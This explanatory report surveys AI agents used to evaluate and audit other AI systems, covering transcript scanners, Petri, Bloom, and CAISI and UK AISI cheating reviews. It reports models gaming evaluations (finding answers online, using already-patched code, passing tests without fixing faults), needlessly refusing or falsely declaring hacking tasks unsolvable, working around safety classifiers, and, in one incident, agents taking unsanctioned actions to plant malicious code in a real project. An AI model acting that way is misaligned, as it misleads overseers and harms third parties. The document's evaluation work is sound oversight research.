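# Using AI agents to test and evaluate other AI systems

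## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and government institutes and independent researchers test many of them too. They want to know what a model can do, how reliably it follows instructions, and how it behaves when it has an opportunity to cheat or cause harm. People used to do nearly all the work of writing the tests, running them and reading the results, but AI agents now do a growing part of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company published in September, includes the results of an "automated behavioral audit" as evidence of how the models behave. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of an earlier round, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, in which one AI model probes the model under test and another scores what happened.

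The proposal is that people can give AI agents defined parts of the work of testing an AI system, then rely on the agents' reports when deciding whether the system is fit to use.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People in the field use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, offers more precise definitions. An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Giving a model forty hacking puzzles and counting how many it solves is an evaluation. Verification is narrower and checks whether one particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's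 activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets some standard. An audit may therefore include many evaluations, along with interviews and paperwork that are not part of any evaluation.

Testing and evaluation serve the wider aim of assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems, and says that developers, deployers and outside firms can all provide it. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), uses the terms slightly differently. It applies "testing" to the whole system and "evaluation" to the model inside it, and says the two together give assurance.

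The word "audit" is used differently across this literature. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third parties with deep access to non-public information, and they grade such audits by how little the auditor takes on trust. Anthropic uses "alignment audit" for investigations of its own models. An "auditing agent" in the research literature is often an in-house tool of this kind, and isn't necessarily independent of the developer.

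### What an assurance agent is

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) defines an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal. It uses tools such as a web browser or a code runner, makes decisions in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and loop. An assurance agent is an AI agent that carries out part of the testing or auditing of another AI system, called the target. Each test run leaves a transcript, which many researchers call a log, of the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

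A fixed benchmark script puts the same questions to every target and compares the answers with a key. An assurance agent instead chooses each move based on what the target has just done, so two runs of the same agent may test quite different things. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) notes that this affects supervision, because a test agent can act over time, unlike a fixed test that people can inspect.

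The results also depend on how the testing agent is set up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a testing tool in which an auditor model invents a situation, the target responds, and a judge model scores the result. They gave the auditor some background on a related benchmark, including samples of the target's past behaviour. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for cheating on coding tasks then rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, although the target had not changed.

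A judge model is a language model that scores a transcript against written criteria. It is one kind of scanner, an automated check that looks for a defined pattern in transcripts. Some scanners are fixed rules, such as a search for the words "permission denied". Assurance agents use judges and other scanners, but a single call to a judge model is not itself an agent in the sense above, because it takes in one transcript and returns one score, with no tools and no loop. The boundary is not sharp, since a system that chains many such calls to work through a set of transcripts does enough of a tester's job to count as an agent.

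Finally, a monitor watches a deployed system doing real work. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes monitoring as a supplement to checks before release, in which the monitor looks for violations of stated properties and triggers a response, and its value depends largely on whether the response comes before the damage. A tester working before release has no such deadline, and it can repeat a case, vary it, and put the target in a simulated situation that would be dangerous if it were real. Anthropic reports testing and monitoring separately in its September card, although the same scanner can be used for both, live or after the event.

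### One test from design to decision

Dubois and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several research groups, call the current way of analysing transcripts "semi-automated". Their worked example shows roughly what they mean.

The first step is to choose the question. The team wanted to know how well AI models perform tasks relevant to cybersecurity, and then whether they could trust the test used to measure this. People chose both questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that tools can take over the hosting, the running and much of the statistics, but evaluators should remain responsible for deciding what to ask. An agent can help make a question more precise, for example by pointing out that a category has no clear definition.

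The next step is to build the test. Here the team used an existing benchmark, Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles that each require the solver to find a hidden string of text. An agent could have done much of this step. In a tool like Petri, a person writes a seed instruction that briefly describes a situation, and the auditor model makes up the rest, including the user's messages and the outputs of imaginary tools. People still define the behaviour that the test is meant to bring out. The target may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves. The Cybench team told the models that they were solving cybersecurity tasks and did not mention an evaluation, but a target can still guess that it is in one.

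The test takes little human effort to run. Software ran ten passes through the 40 puzzles, for a total of 400 attempts, each inside a sealed computing environment.

The division of labour between people and models is most intricate when they read the transcripts. The scores were lower than the team expected, so researchers opened a handful of transcripts and found that the target model had sometimes refused to continue, calling a step "too dangerous". They wrote a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it caught only a few cases and missed refusals that were worded differently. They replaced it with a judge model that sorted transcripts into four grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and tried it on ten transcripts, then on twenty. The judge sometimes continued working on the hacking puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they had to rewrite its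 instructions. The judge could cover a database of 1,247 transcripts, but only because researchers had read some beforehand to learn what to look for, and one of them labelled a set by hand afterwards to check its grades.

An agent can also summarise the evaluation by counting the cases, drawing the charts and drafting the text. Anthropic's September card has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", so a model now also comments on the finished report.

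The last step is deciding whether to release the system, repair it, or test it again. Nothing technical prevents a company from giving this decision to an agent too, but the people who build these tools do not propose it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that labels the stages of a long run and links each label to the supporting passage in the transcript. The reviewer remains responsible for judging what the evidence supports.

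### From written attacks to auditing agents

The idea of using AI to test AI is a few years older than the agents. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions designed to draw harmful replies from another. This was an automated form of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Slater and colleagues say there is interest in automating red teaming because human experts are expensive and hard to find in large numbers.

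In 2025, Anthropic presented three agents built to help audit its new models. The first, an investigator, formed and tested its own hypotheses about what was wrong with a target model. It could chat with the target, search its training data and use tools to examine its internal workings. The second designed, coded and ran behavioural tests on request. The third held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agents' success varied considerably in trials on models with planted faults.

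Anthropic gave two motives, scale and validation. An alignment audit takes a great deal of researchers' time, and people without assistance might not keep up as the number of models grows and each needs more checking. It is also hard to know whether an audit has caught everything. Auditing games partly solve this problem by having auditors look for a fault that others have deliberately put into a model, so that their success can be scored. But a human auditor can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Human auditors also differ in skill, and Anthropic thought it close to impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. An agent can restart from an identical state as often as the researchers like, so they can compare its success rate with and without a particular tool.

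An agent used to scale up auditing only has to find faults, by any method, but one used as a stand-in for human auditors has to struggle where they do, because otherwise a tool that helps the agent may not help a person. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation, and that this limits what can be learned from the trials about human auditing. The planted faults may also differ from those that arise naturally.

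### Six premises

A shortage of auditors does not by itself justify relying on agents. The full case needs six premises.

1. The evidence has outgrown human readers. If this is false, people can read the transcripts themselves, and an agent saves money at the price of a new source of error.

2. Agents can do defined parts of the checking competently. If they cannot, their flags waste reviewers' time. A clean report is then worthless as evidence, though it may still reassure people.

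3. People can measure the agents' error rates and allow for them. The relevant numbers are the detection rate, which is the share of real cases that a check flags; the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags; and the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is among all the cases examined. Without some grip on these, a report of five flagged transcripts is compatible with five real cases, with none, or with fifty.

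4. Further agents can catch the errors that remain. This fails if the agents have correlated errors, mistakes that several of them tend to make on the same cases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of one of Anthropic's assessments, raises the worry directly: the evaluators came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A second agent would then add confidence without adding much accuracy.

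5. The agent reports faithfully what it found. If it does not, it may notice a fault and leave it out. A good detection rate in trials would then tell people little about the reports they actually receive.

6. People can check the report well enough to decide. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* describes the failure as accepting agent-made tests, arguments and summaries as assurance without sufficient challenge. The agent would then be making the decision in all but name.

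Some of these premises matter more than others. If the first is false, the practice is merely unnecessary. The case could still hold without the fourth if the errors were small and well measured, or if people did the second reading. The fifth and sixth are harder to do without, since every finding has to pass through a report and a reader. The second and third can be true to different degrees. An agent may be reliable at spotting a missing software tool and poor at spotting deception, so how far these two premises hold may well depend on the task.

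Kirgis and colleagues consider an objection that threatens several of the premises. If language models are too unreliable to trust untested, then a model used to read the tests must itself be evaluated, and so must whatever evaluates it, without end. They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a fixed stretch of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a competent grader. This seems right for narrow questions. The reply is less reassuring for an investigator agent, because choosing its own questions and keeping a long inquiry in order is the kind of work they describe as hard.

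### Has the evidence outgrown its readers?

Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, examined a single test in which an AI agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up as a paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The main agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents produced 89% of the text. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all, or about four months of full-time work. This estimate is rough, since nobody would read every line of program output with equal care, but it covers only one run of one test, and judging the quality of the research takes a specialist. In the Cybench example, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, so 400 attempts could use up to a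 billion.

Kirgis and colleagues show why a benchmark score is often not enough without reading the transcripts. They examined the airline part of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's own policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed these tasks, the share of tasks that an AI agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the transcripts showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the rules roughly four times as often. In a related project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), automated reading of transcripts revealed that an agent supplied with the same family of tests had test examples in its instructions. The researchers discovered this only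 after they had finished running the agent.

These cases are good evidence that someone should read transcripts, but weaker evidence that an AI must do it. A patient person could go through 50 airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues checked every question by hand after judge models had produced a first list.

The better argument for the premise is that reading a random sample can miss rare behaviour. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share *p* of transcripts and a person reads *n* of them at random. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one half, ten transcripts are almost certain to include a case. In Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered. At a rate of one in 10,000, a person who read 1,000 outputs would have less than a one-in-ten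 chance of seeing an example, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

The first premise holds for very long runs and for rare behaviour, where much of the concern about advanced models lies. For common faults in short tests, a careful person can still find them by reading a random sample. Where the premise holds, it gives people a reason to want help reading transcripts, but it doesn't show that the help is any good. Pilditch and colleagues, who build such tools, point out that a judge model produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and makes errors that are difficult to verify. They warn that careless use of these tools could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

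## Agents that read test logs for errors and cheating

Assurance agents that read transcripts are the easiest kind to check, because a person can later look up the passage behind any flag. Evaluators use them to find out whether a test score means what it appears to mean. Most are simple programs that pass each transcript to a judge model and collect the answers.

### How a completed test can give a wrong score

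A test can finish and still give a badly wrong score. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents chemistry questions to answer with search and lookup tools. One model, gpt-oss-20b, appeared to get 52% of them right. In many of its runs, however, the software serving the model failed to recognise its requests for data and returned them as plain text, which ended the run. In the runs without this failure, the model got 97% right.

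Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from across the field. On some benchmarks, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. Refusals usually count as failures too, although the model may be able to do the task. Some tasks are impossible as written, because the reference answer is wrong or the instructions leave something out. Graders can also reject good answers. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could fail there for calling a line on a chart "light blue" when the answer key had "blue".

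A score can also come out too high when the target reaches the answer by a route that the test's designers did not intend. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide such cheating into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the target gets information that gives the answer away. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They define cheating by the damage it does to the measurement, so a reviewer has to know what the designers intended but not what the model meant to do. Transcripts often don't include the designers' intent, which causes much of the difficulty of reading them by machine.

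### The CAISI reviewer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, wanted to search its past evaluations for cheating but had far too many transcripts for its staff to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes the system it built to search them.

For each transcript, the software assembles a prompt from three parts:

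- A rubric lists the kinds of cheating known to be possible on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and what to exclude. It has an "other" category for anything unforeseen, and a separate flag for cheating that led directly to a successful solution.
- The transcript itself includes the instructions, the target's messages, its tool calls and the responses to them.
- Task metadata gives the score that the target received and information about the intended solution, such as the official repair for a software fault.

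Three different models then read the prompt. Each selects categories and gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers for each one. The software averages the confidence scores, and CAISI reported the detections that averaged 5 or more. Scores of 8, 6 and 2, for example, would pass. The scores are the models' own ratings, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that a model is right 80% of the time. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but not of a mistake that all three make.

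The design took a lot of trial and error, which CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes. Early versions deliberately flagged too much, including any internet search and any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff reasoned that they could reduce false alarms later but might never learn of a kind of cheating that the system missed entirely. They then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the rubric. When the three models disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it.

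The reviewer models struggled to tell from the transcript alone whether the target had passed the task, so CAISI included the result in the metadata. They also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for cheating, because puzzle designers hide the answers in all sorts of places. CAISI found that the reviewers were significantly more reliable when the metadata also included the official solution for comparison.

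On the Cybench hacking puzzles, CAISI found four runs in which a model solved a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its older o3. Hamin and Edelman put the rate at 0.3% of the logs. CAISI had also run five models once each on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents must repair real faults in open-source software. In two runs (0.1% of the logs), o3 consulted a later version of the software that already contained the repair. In five runs (0.2%), o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault.

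The five passes added at most one percentage point to o4-mini's score. The rate was higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where the agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability. Several models produced the required effect on the test server without exploiting that vulnerability, and some tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

Staff confirmed each of these successful cases by hand, so false positives are probably not a problem, but missed cases may be. CAISI presents the rates as lower bounds and doesn't estimate how many cases the reviewer missed. It also found that failed attempts at a shortcut were much more common than successful ones. In one comparison, all 14 models tried guessing a Cybench answer at least once, and no guess worked. Failed attempts can't be identified from scores, because a failed shortcut and an honest failure both count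 as zero.

CAISI used the findings to fix its tests. It took its coding evaluations offline, limited internet access in the cybersecurity ones, and rewrote the rules in the prompts. One old rule had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the software's source code. A reviewer that applied this rule literally would flag legitimate work. The clearer prompts reduced false positives, so the wording of the old rules had caused some of the reviewer's apparent errors.

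### Seven steps and a refusal scanner

Dubois and colleagues turned this kind of experience into a general method, with contributions from CAISI. Their examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs scanners over large numbers of transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built it with Meridian Labs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some ready-made scanners, including ones for refusals, evaluation awareness and calls to missing tools. The method's seven steps are as follows, with the refusal scanner as the example.

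1. *Define the purpose.* The team wanted to know whether they could trust their low Cybench scores.
2. *Prepare a database.* They removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that each model had the same number of attempts.
3. *Explore the logs.* They read some transcripts themselves. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some of these on purpose, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, or hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones.
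4. *Refine the question.* "Can the scores be trusted?" became a question about refusals, with specific signs to look for.
5. *Develop the scanner.* This involves deciding how much of the transcript the scanner reads at a time and what kind of score it gives.
6. *Validate it.* People label a sample, and the team compares the scanner's answers with theirs.
7. *Use the results.* The team could rerun the attempts that ended in refusal, or test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

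The team's keyword search missed refusals that were phrased differently, and they would have had to revise a longer list for each new generation of models. They replaced the search with a judge model that sorts transcripts by what the agent does. In a partial refusal, the agent balks but then makes real progress. In an indirect refusal, it avoids the task without saying so, which a list of phrases is unlikely to catch. In a critical refusal, it never attempts the task. Everything else counts as no refusal. The judge reads the whole transcript because an agent that refuses at the start may comply later.

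For validation, the team compared the judge's answers with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. On the plain question of whether the agent had refused, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

It reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The judge chose the same one of the four categories as the researcher 99.0% of the time.

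Results of this kind are rarely much better, and refusal is a favourable case. Dubois and colleagues consider it relatively objective, so they let one person do the labelling. For more subjective qualities, they recommend several raters who cannot see the scanner's output. They also warn that a validation sample must include transcripts the scanner did not flag, because flagged transcripts alone cannot show what it missed. They cite work on MALT, a dataset of labelled transcripts from the evaluation group METR, which suggests that scanners detect explicit signs of cheating better than subtle ones.

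While going through the validation results, the team noticed that some models gave up on a puzzle by claiming it was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to cover this and ran the judge on the same labelled set again. The change was sensible, but it meant the set was no longer a fresh test. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on transcripts that weren't used to refine the rubric. Even then, a high F1 score shows only that the scanner and the labeller apply the same definition, which may still leave out something important, as the original one did here.

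### What the UK institute found in 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI published *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* in October 2025. It covers all 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 private hacking tasks ten times. The institute identified the models only by codes such as B4.

The most serious problem was that B4 refused to attempt some tasks. About 30% of its transcripts were suspiciously long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in these transcripts were some variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The published pass rate would not have shown these refusals. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks that B4 had never tried.

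Researchers found the refusals without a language model, by reading a handful of transcripts themselves. A chart of transcript lengths then showed how common the refusals were, and a search for one stock phrase confirmed the figure. Keyword matching failed for Dubois and colleagues because refusals varied in wording, but B4 kept using the same phrase.

The judge model was more useful for detecting what UK AISI calls soft refusals, in which a model stops working and declares the task impossible or asks the user for help. The judge checked each message separately for anything equivalent to a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". The researchers had first given it whole transcripts, but found its answers less reliable. On ten tasks that no model had solved, three of the models made such statements in 20–60% of their messages.

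UK AISI checked the scanner only by looking over some of its positive and negative results, and says a statistical validation would have been better, so the percentages for soft refusals are rough. Cost also limited the scanning. Scanning 90 transcripts of failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per statement, though probably less because successful attempts tend to be shorter.

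### Reading transcripts after an incident

The institute used these methods in an emergency in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. During a hacking exercise, an agent with open internet access had been trying to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts.

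The investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The investigation also found that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. The prompt error cannot fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way with the correct instructions.

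UK AISI credits the review to scanning and expert reading together, so the episode supports pairing them but doesn't show how accurate the scanner was. It does show the drawback of reading transcripts only afterwards. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general network monitoring, not designed for the purpose, detected it three days later. The institute is now introducing monitoring of evaluations as they run.

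Anthropic faced the same delay problem on a much larger scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's two-stage search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review. That was still too many for people to read, and Anthropic used its own models to help work out what had happened. The search did not find an incident from January until August.

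### Labels that follow the rule and misdescribe the run

A scanner can work exactly as designed and still mislead the people who read its labels. Adeniji and colleagues studied this with fixed-rule scanners in an experiment where they knew the ground truth. They gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator rigged so that each answer had a 15% chance of being wrong. One scanner recorded whether the model had checked the calculator, and it counted any repeated request for the same calculation as a check.

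In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model used 6 instead without comment and got the final answer right. The scanner recorded no check, which was correct under its rule. Someone who saw only that label might conclude that the model had trusted the calculator, when it had rejected the result. Of the errors whose effect the researchers could trace, one model silently corrected 10% and another 85%.

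The rule also wrongly credited models with checking a calculation when they were stuck in a loop and repeating it. When one of the researchers reviewed 81 runs, the scanner's label matched the human judgement in 67, or 83%. The reviewer found genuine checking in only six runs, so a scanner that never reported checking would have matched in 75.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

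κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same rates of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Here it was about 0.76, so κ = (0.83 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scanner had credited 16 runs with a check, and the reviewer accepted four of them. The reviewer could see the automatic labels, which may have raised their agreement.

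Two people labelled a random sample without seeing any labels, and they agreed with each other no better, with a kappa of 0.29 again. A judge model could replace the crude rule and might well recognise a loop, but if people cannot reliably tell from a transcript whether a model verified something, there is no firm standard to validate the judge against.

A judge model's findings can be misleading when the transcript contains only a summary of the tested model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) used Inspect Scout to build a scanner for transcripts in which the model's stated reasoning does not lead to its answer, including cases where the reasoning is too thin to have produced it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of inconsistency, 26% on a multiple-choice test, and most of those cases involved thin reasoning. But Santano acknowledges that Gemini returned only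 a summary of its reasoning. The full reasoning may have been more substantial, in which case the scanner applied its rule correctly but the result is weak evidence about the model.

### Results that depend on the scanning model

Mohl and colleagues wrote scanners for four flaws in benchmarks, ran each with two models, and compared the results with human grades. The table gives the detection and false-positive rates for each.

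| Flaw | GPT-5.4: detected | GPT-5.4: false positives | Claude Sonnet 4.6: detected | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the target | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

For three types of flaw, GPT-5.4 caught more cases than Sonnet 4.6 but also raised more false alarms. For unclear answer formats, Sonnet 4.6 did more of both. These estimates are imprecise because there were few confirmed cases. For broken tools, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases caught is 42% to 100% for GPT-5.4 and 0% to 46% for Sonnet 4.6, so the true gap could be much smaller than the measured one.

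Broken tools were hard to judge because commands often fail in agent transcripts, and whether a failure is a flaw in the test depends on what the designers wanted. CORE-Bench's designers leave some software uninstalled on purpose, because setting it up is part of the task, but the scanners flagged this as a fault. On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for improper access to the answer, probably because the tasks consist of looking for hidden information.

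The scanners still found flaws that people then confirmed, including CORE-Bench tasks in which the agent could read the answer from the plotting code without running the analysis. Mohl and colleagues say that some of the flaws would have been difficult or impossible for their human reviewers to identify unaided.

Santano ran a similar comparison on 60 transcripts. Most of the inconsistent ones were real transcripts edited so that the correct label was known. With the same prompt, the detection rate was 39% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's rate may be lower partly because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. Santano chose Opus 4.6 because it did best on these transcripts, so its 71% is probably slightly too high. Opus 4.6 correctly identified none of the five cases of self-contradictory reasoning.

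These differences matter most when a scan finds nothing. If the scanner detects only a share *s* of real cases, the chance of catching a flaw at least once in *n* transcripts falls from 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, where *p* is again the share of transcripts affected. Mohl and colleagues assumed a detection rate of 50% and calculated that about 120 transcripts without a violation would rule out, with 95% confidence, a flaw affecting 5% of transcripts. At the rates they later measured for broken tools, 120 transcripts would give a 99% chance of catching such a flaw with GPT-5.4 and a 64% chance with Sonnet 4.6. These calculations leave out false alarms, which raise separate problems. Two evaluators could therefore run the same scanner on the same logs with different models, both find nothing, and have very different grounds for believing that the test was sound.

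## Agents that write and run behavioural tests

Agents that write tests determine what goes into a transcript, and a scanner can only find what is there. When one of these agents finds nothing wrong, the target may have behaved well, or the test may have been poor. AI developers already rely on such agents. Anthropic, for example, has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

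### How Petri turns a seed into a score

Anthropic released Petri (the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) as open-source software in October 2025. The company used it to study whistleblowing, where a model decides for itself to disclose what looks like wrongdoing by an organisation.

A test of this kind goes as follows.

1. The researcher writes the seed instruction. It puts the target to work as an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation, with a routine task and with signs of wrongdoing deep in a large pile of documents.
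2. The auditor makes a plan and sets the scene. It writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, and defines some tools, for example one for opening files and one for sending email.
3. The auditor sends the task, such as summarising the documents for tomorrow's meeting. The target asks to open a file, and the auditor invents the contents.
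4. The target comes across the wrongdoing. It may carry on with the summary, raise the matter with the user, or try to report it to someone else. If it refuses the task or remarks that this looks like a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, there are 38 built-in scoring dimensions. Each gets a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages.

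Anthropic then changed one feature of the situation at a time and reran the tests on seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average whistleblowing score, about 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale Petri used then. GPT-5 scored about 0.25, and less than 0.05 when its instructions no longer gave it freedom to act on its own. Scores also tended to fall when the organisation's leaders were not complicit. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, and Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing harm. Petri suits this kind of experiment because a researcher can change a sentence in the seed and get a new set of transcripts after a few minutes' work.

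Results are hard to count when the auditor has rolled back a conversation, because the conversation then has several branches. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures. Suppose a conversation has three branches, and the target mentions being tested in the first two but not in the last. The rate of evaluation awareness is zero if only the last branch counts, 100% if one branch is enough to count the whole conversation, and two thirds if each branch counts separately.

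The scores also have no natural unit. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target through 181 seeds with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. It says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. An average deception score of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean the model deceives people in 2% of real conversations.

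### Bloom and the measurement of one behaviour

Researchers use Petri to explore what a model might do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model does one particular thing. The researcher first names and defines the behaviour. One of the paper's examples is delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet.

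Bloom then works in four stages. In the *understanding* stage, an agent reads the definition and any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of what counts as the behaviour and why it matters. In *ideation*, it writes many detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt. In *rollout*, an agent plays out the scenarios with the target, inventing user messages and tool outputs as Petri's auditor does, until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. In *judgment*, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model writes a report on the whole set. The agent cannot roll back a conversation, because a count would mean little if it could retry the ones that went badly.

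The main result is the elicitation rate:

elicitation rate = (transcripts that score 7 or more) / (all transcripts)

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure how often 16 models showed each of four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. The rates describe how models behave in the scenarios Bloom wrote, which may be much more likely to provoke these behaviours than ordinary use.

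To check the judge, the team labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The rankings by Claude Opus 4.1 and by people had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. The sample is small, and the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by looking at Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. The scores also depend on which agent conducts the conversations. One test model had instructions to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, this model scored on average only about one point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about six points higher with the other conducting agents.

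Gupta and colleagues don't recommend Bloom for checking whether code works or a proof is correct, because the judge may not be able to determine this. Bloom also can't reveal behaviour that depends on real consequences.

### Trials with planted behaviours

In 2025, Anthropic tested its evaluation agent, which writes tests on request, by giving it a description of a behaviour. The agent succeeded if its test could distinguish a model with that behaviour implanted from one without it, which happened in 88% of runs. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which VentureBeat lists as self-promotion, deliberately poor work on safety research, and "hardcoding", in which a model writes code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem.

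The clustering of failures matters more than the 88% because if an agent fails at one kind of behaviour in most of its runs, repeating the test will usually give the same wrong answer. If failures were spread evenly, three independent runs would all fail only 0.2% of the time (0.12³), and a developer could simply repeat the test.

Gupta and colleagues used the same ten behaviours to check Bloom, and it distinguished nine of the models from their ordinary counterparts. The exception was self-promotion, but when they read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. Bloom had therefore measured the behaviour correctly. Some of the evaluation agent's failures may also have occurred because the two models behaved alike.

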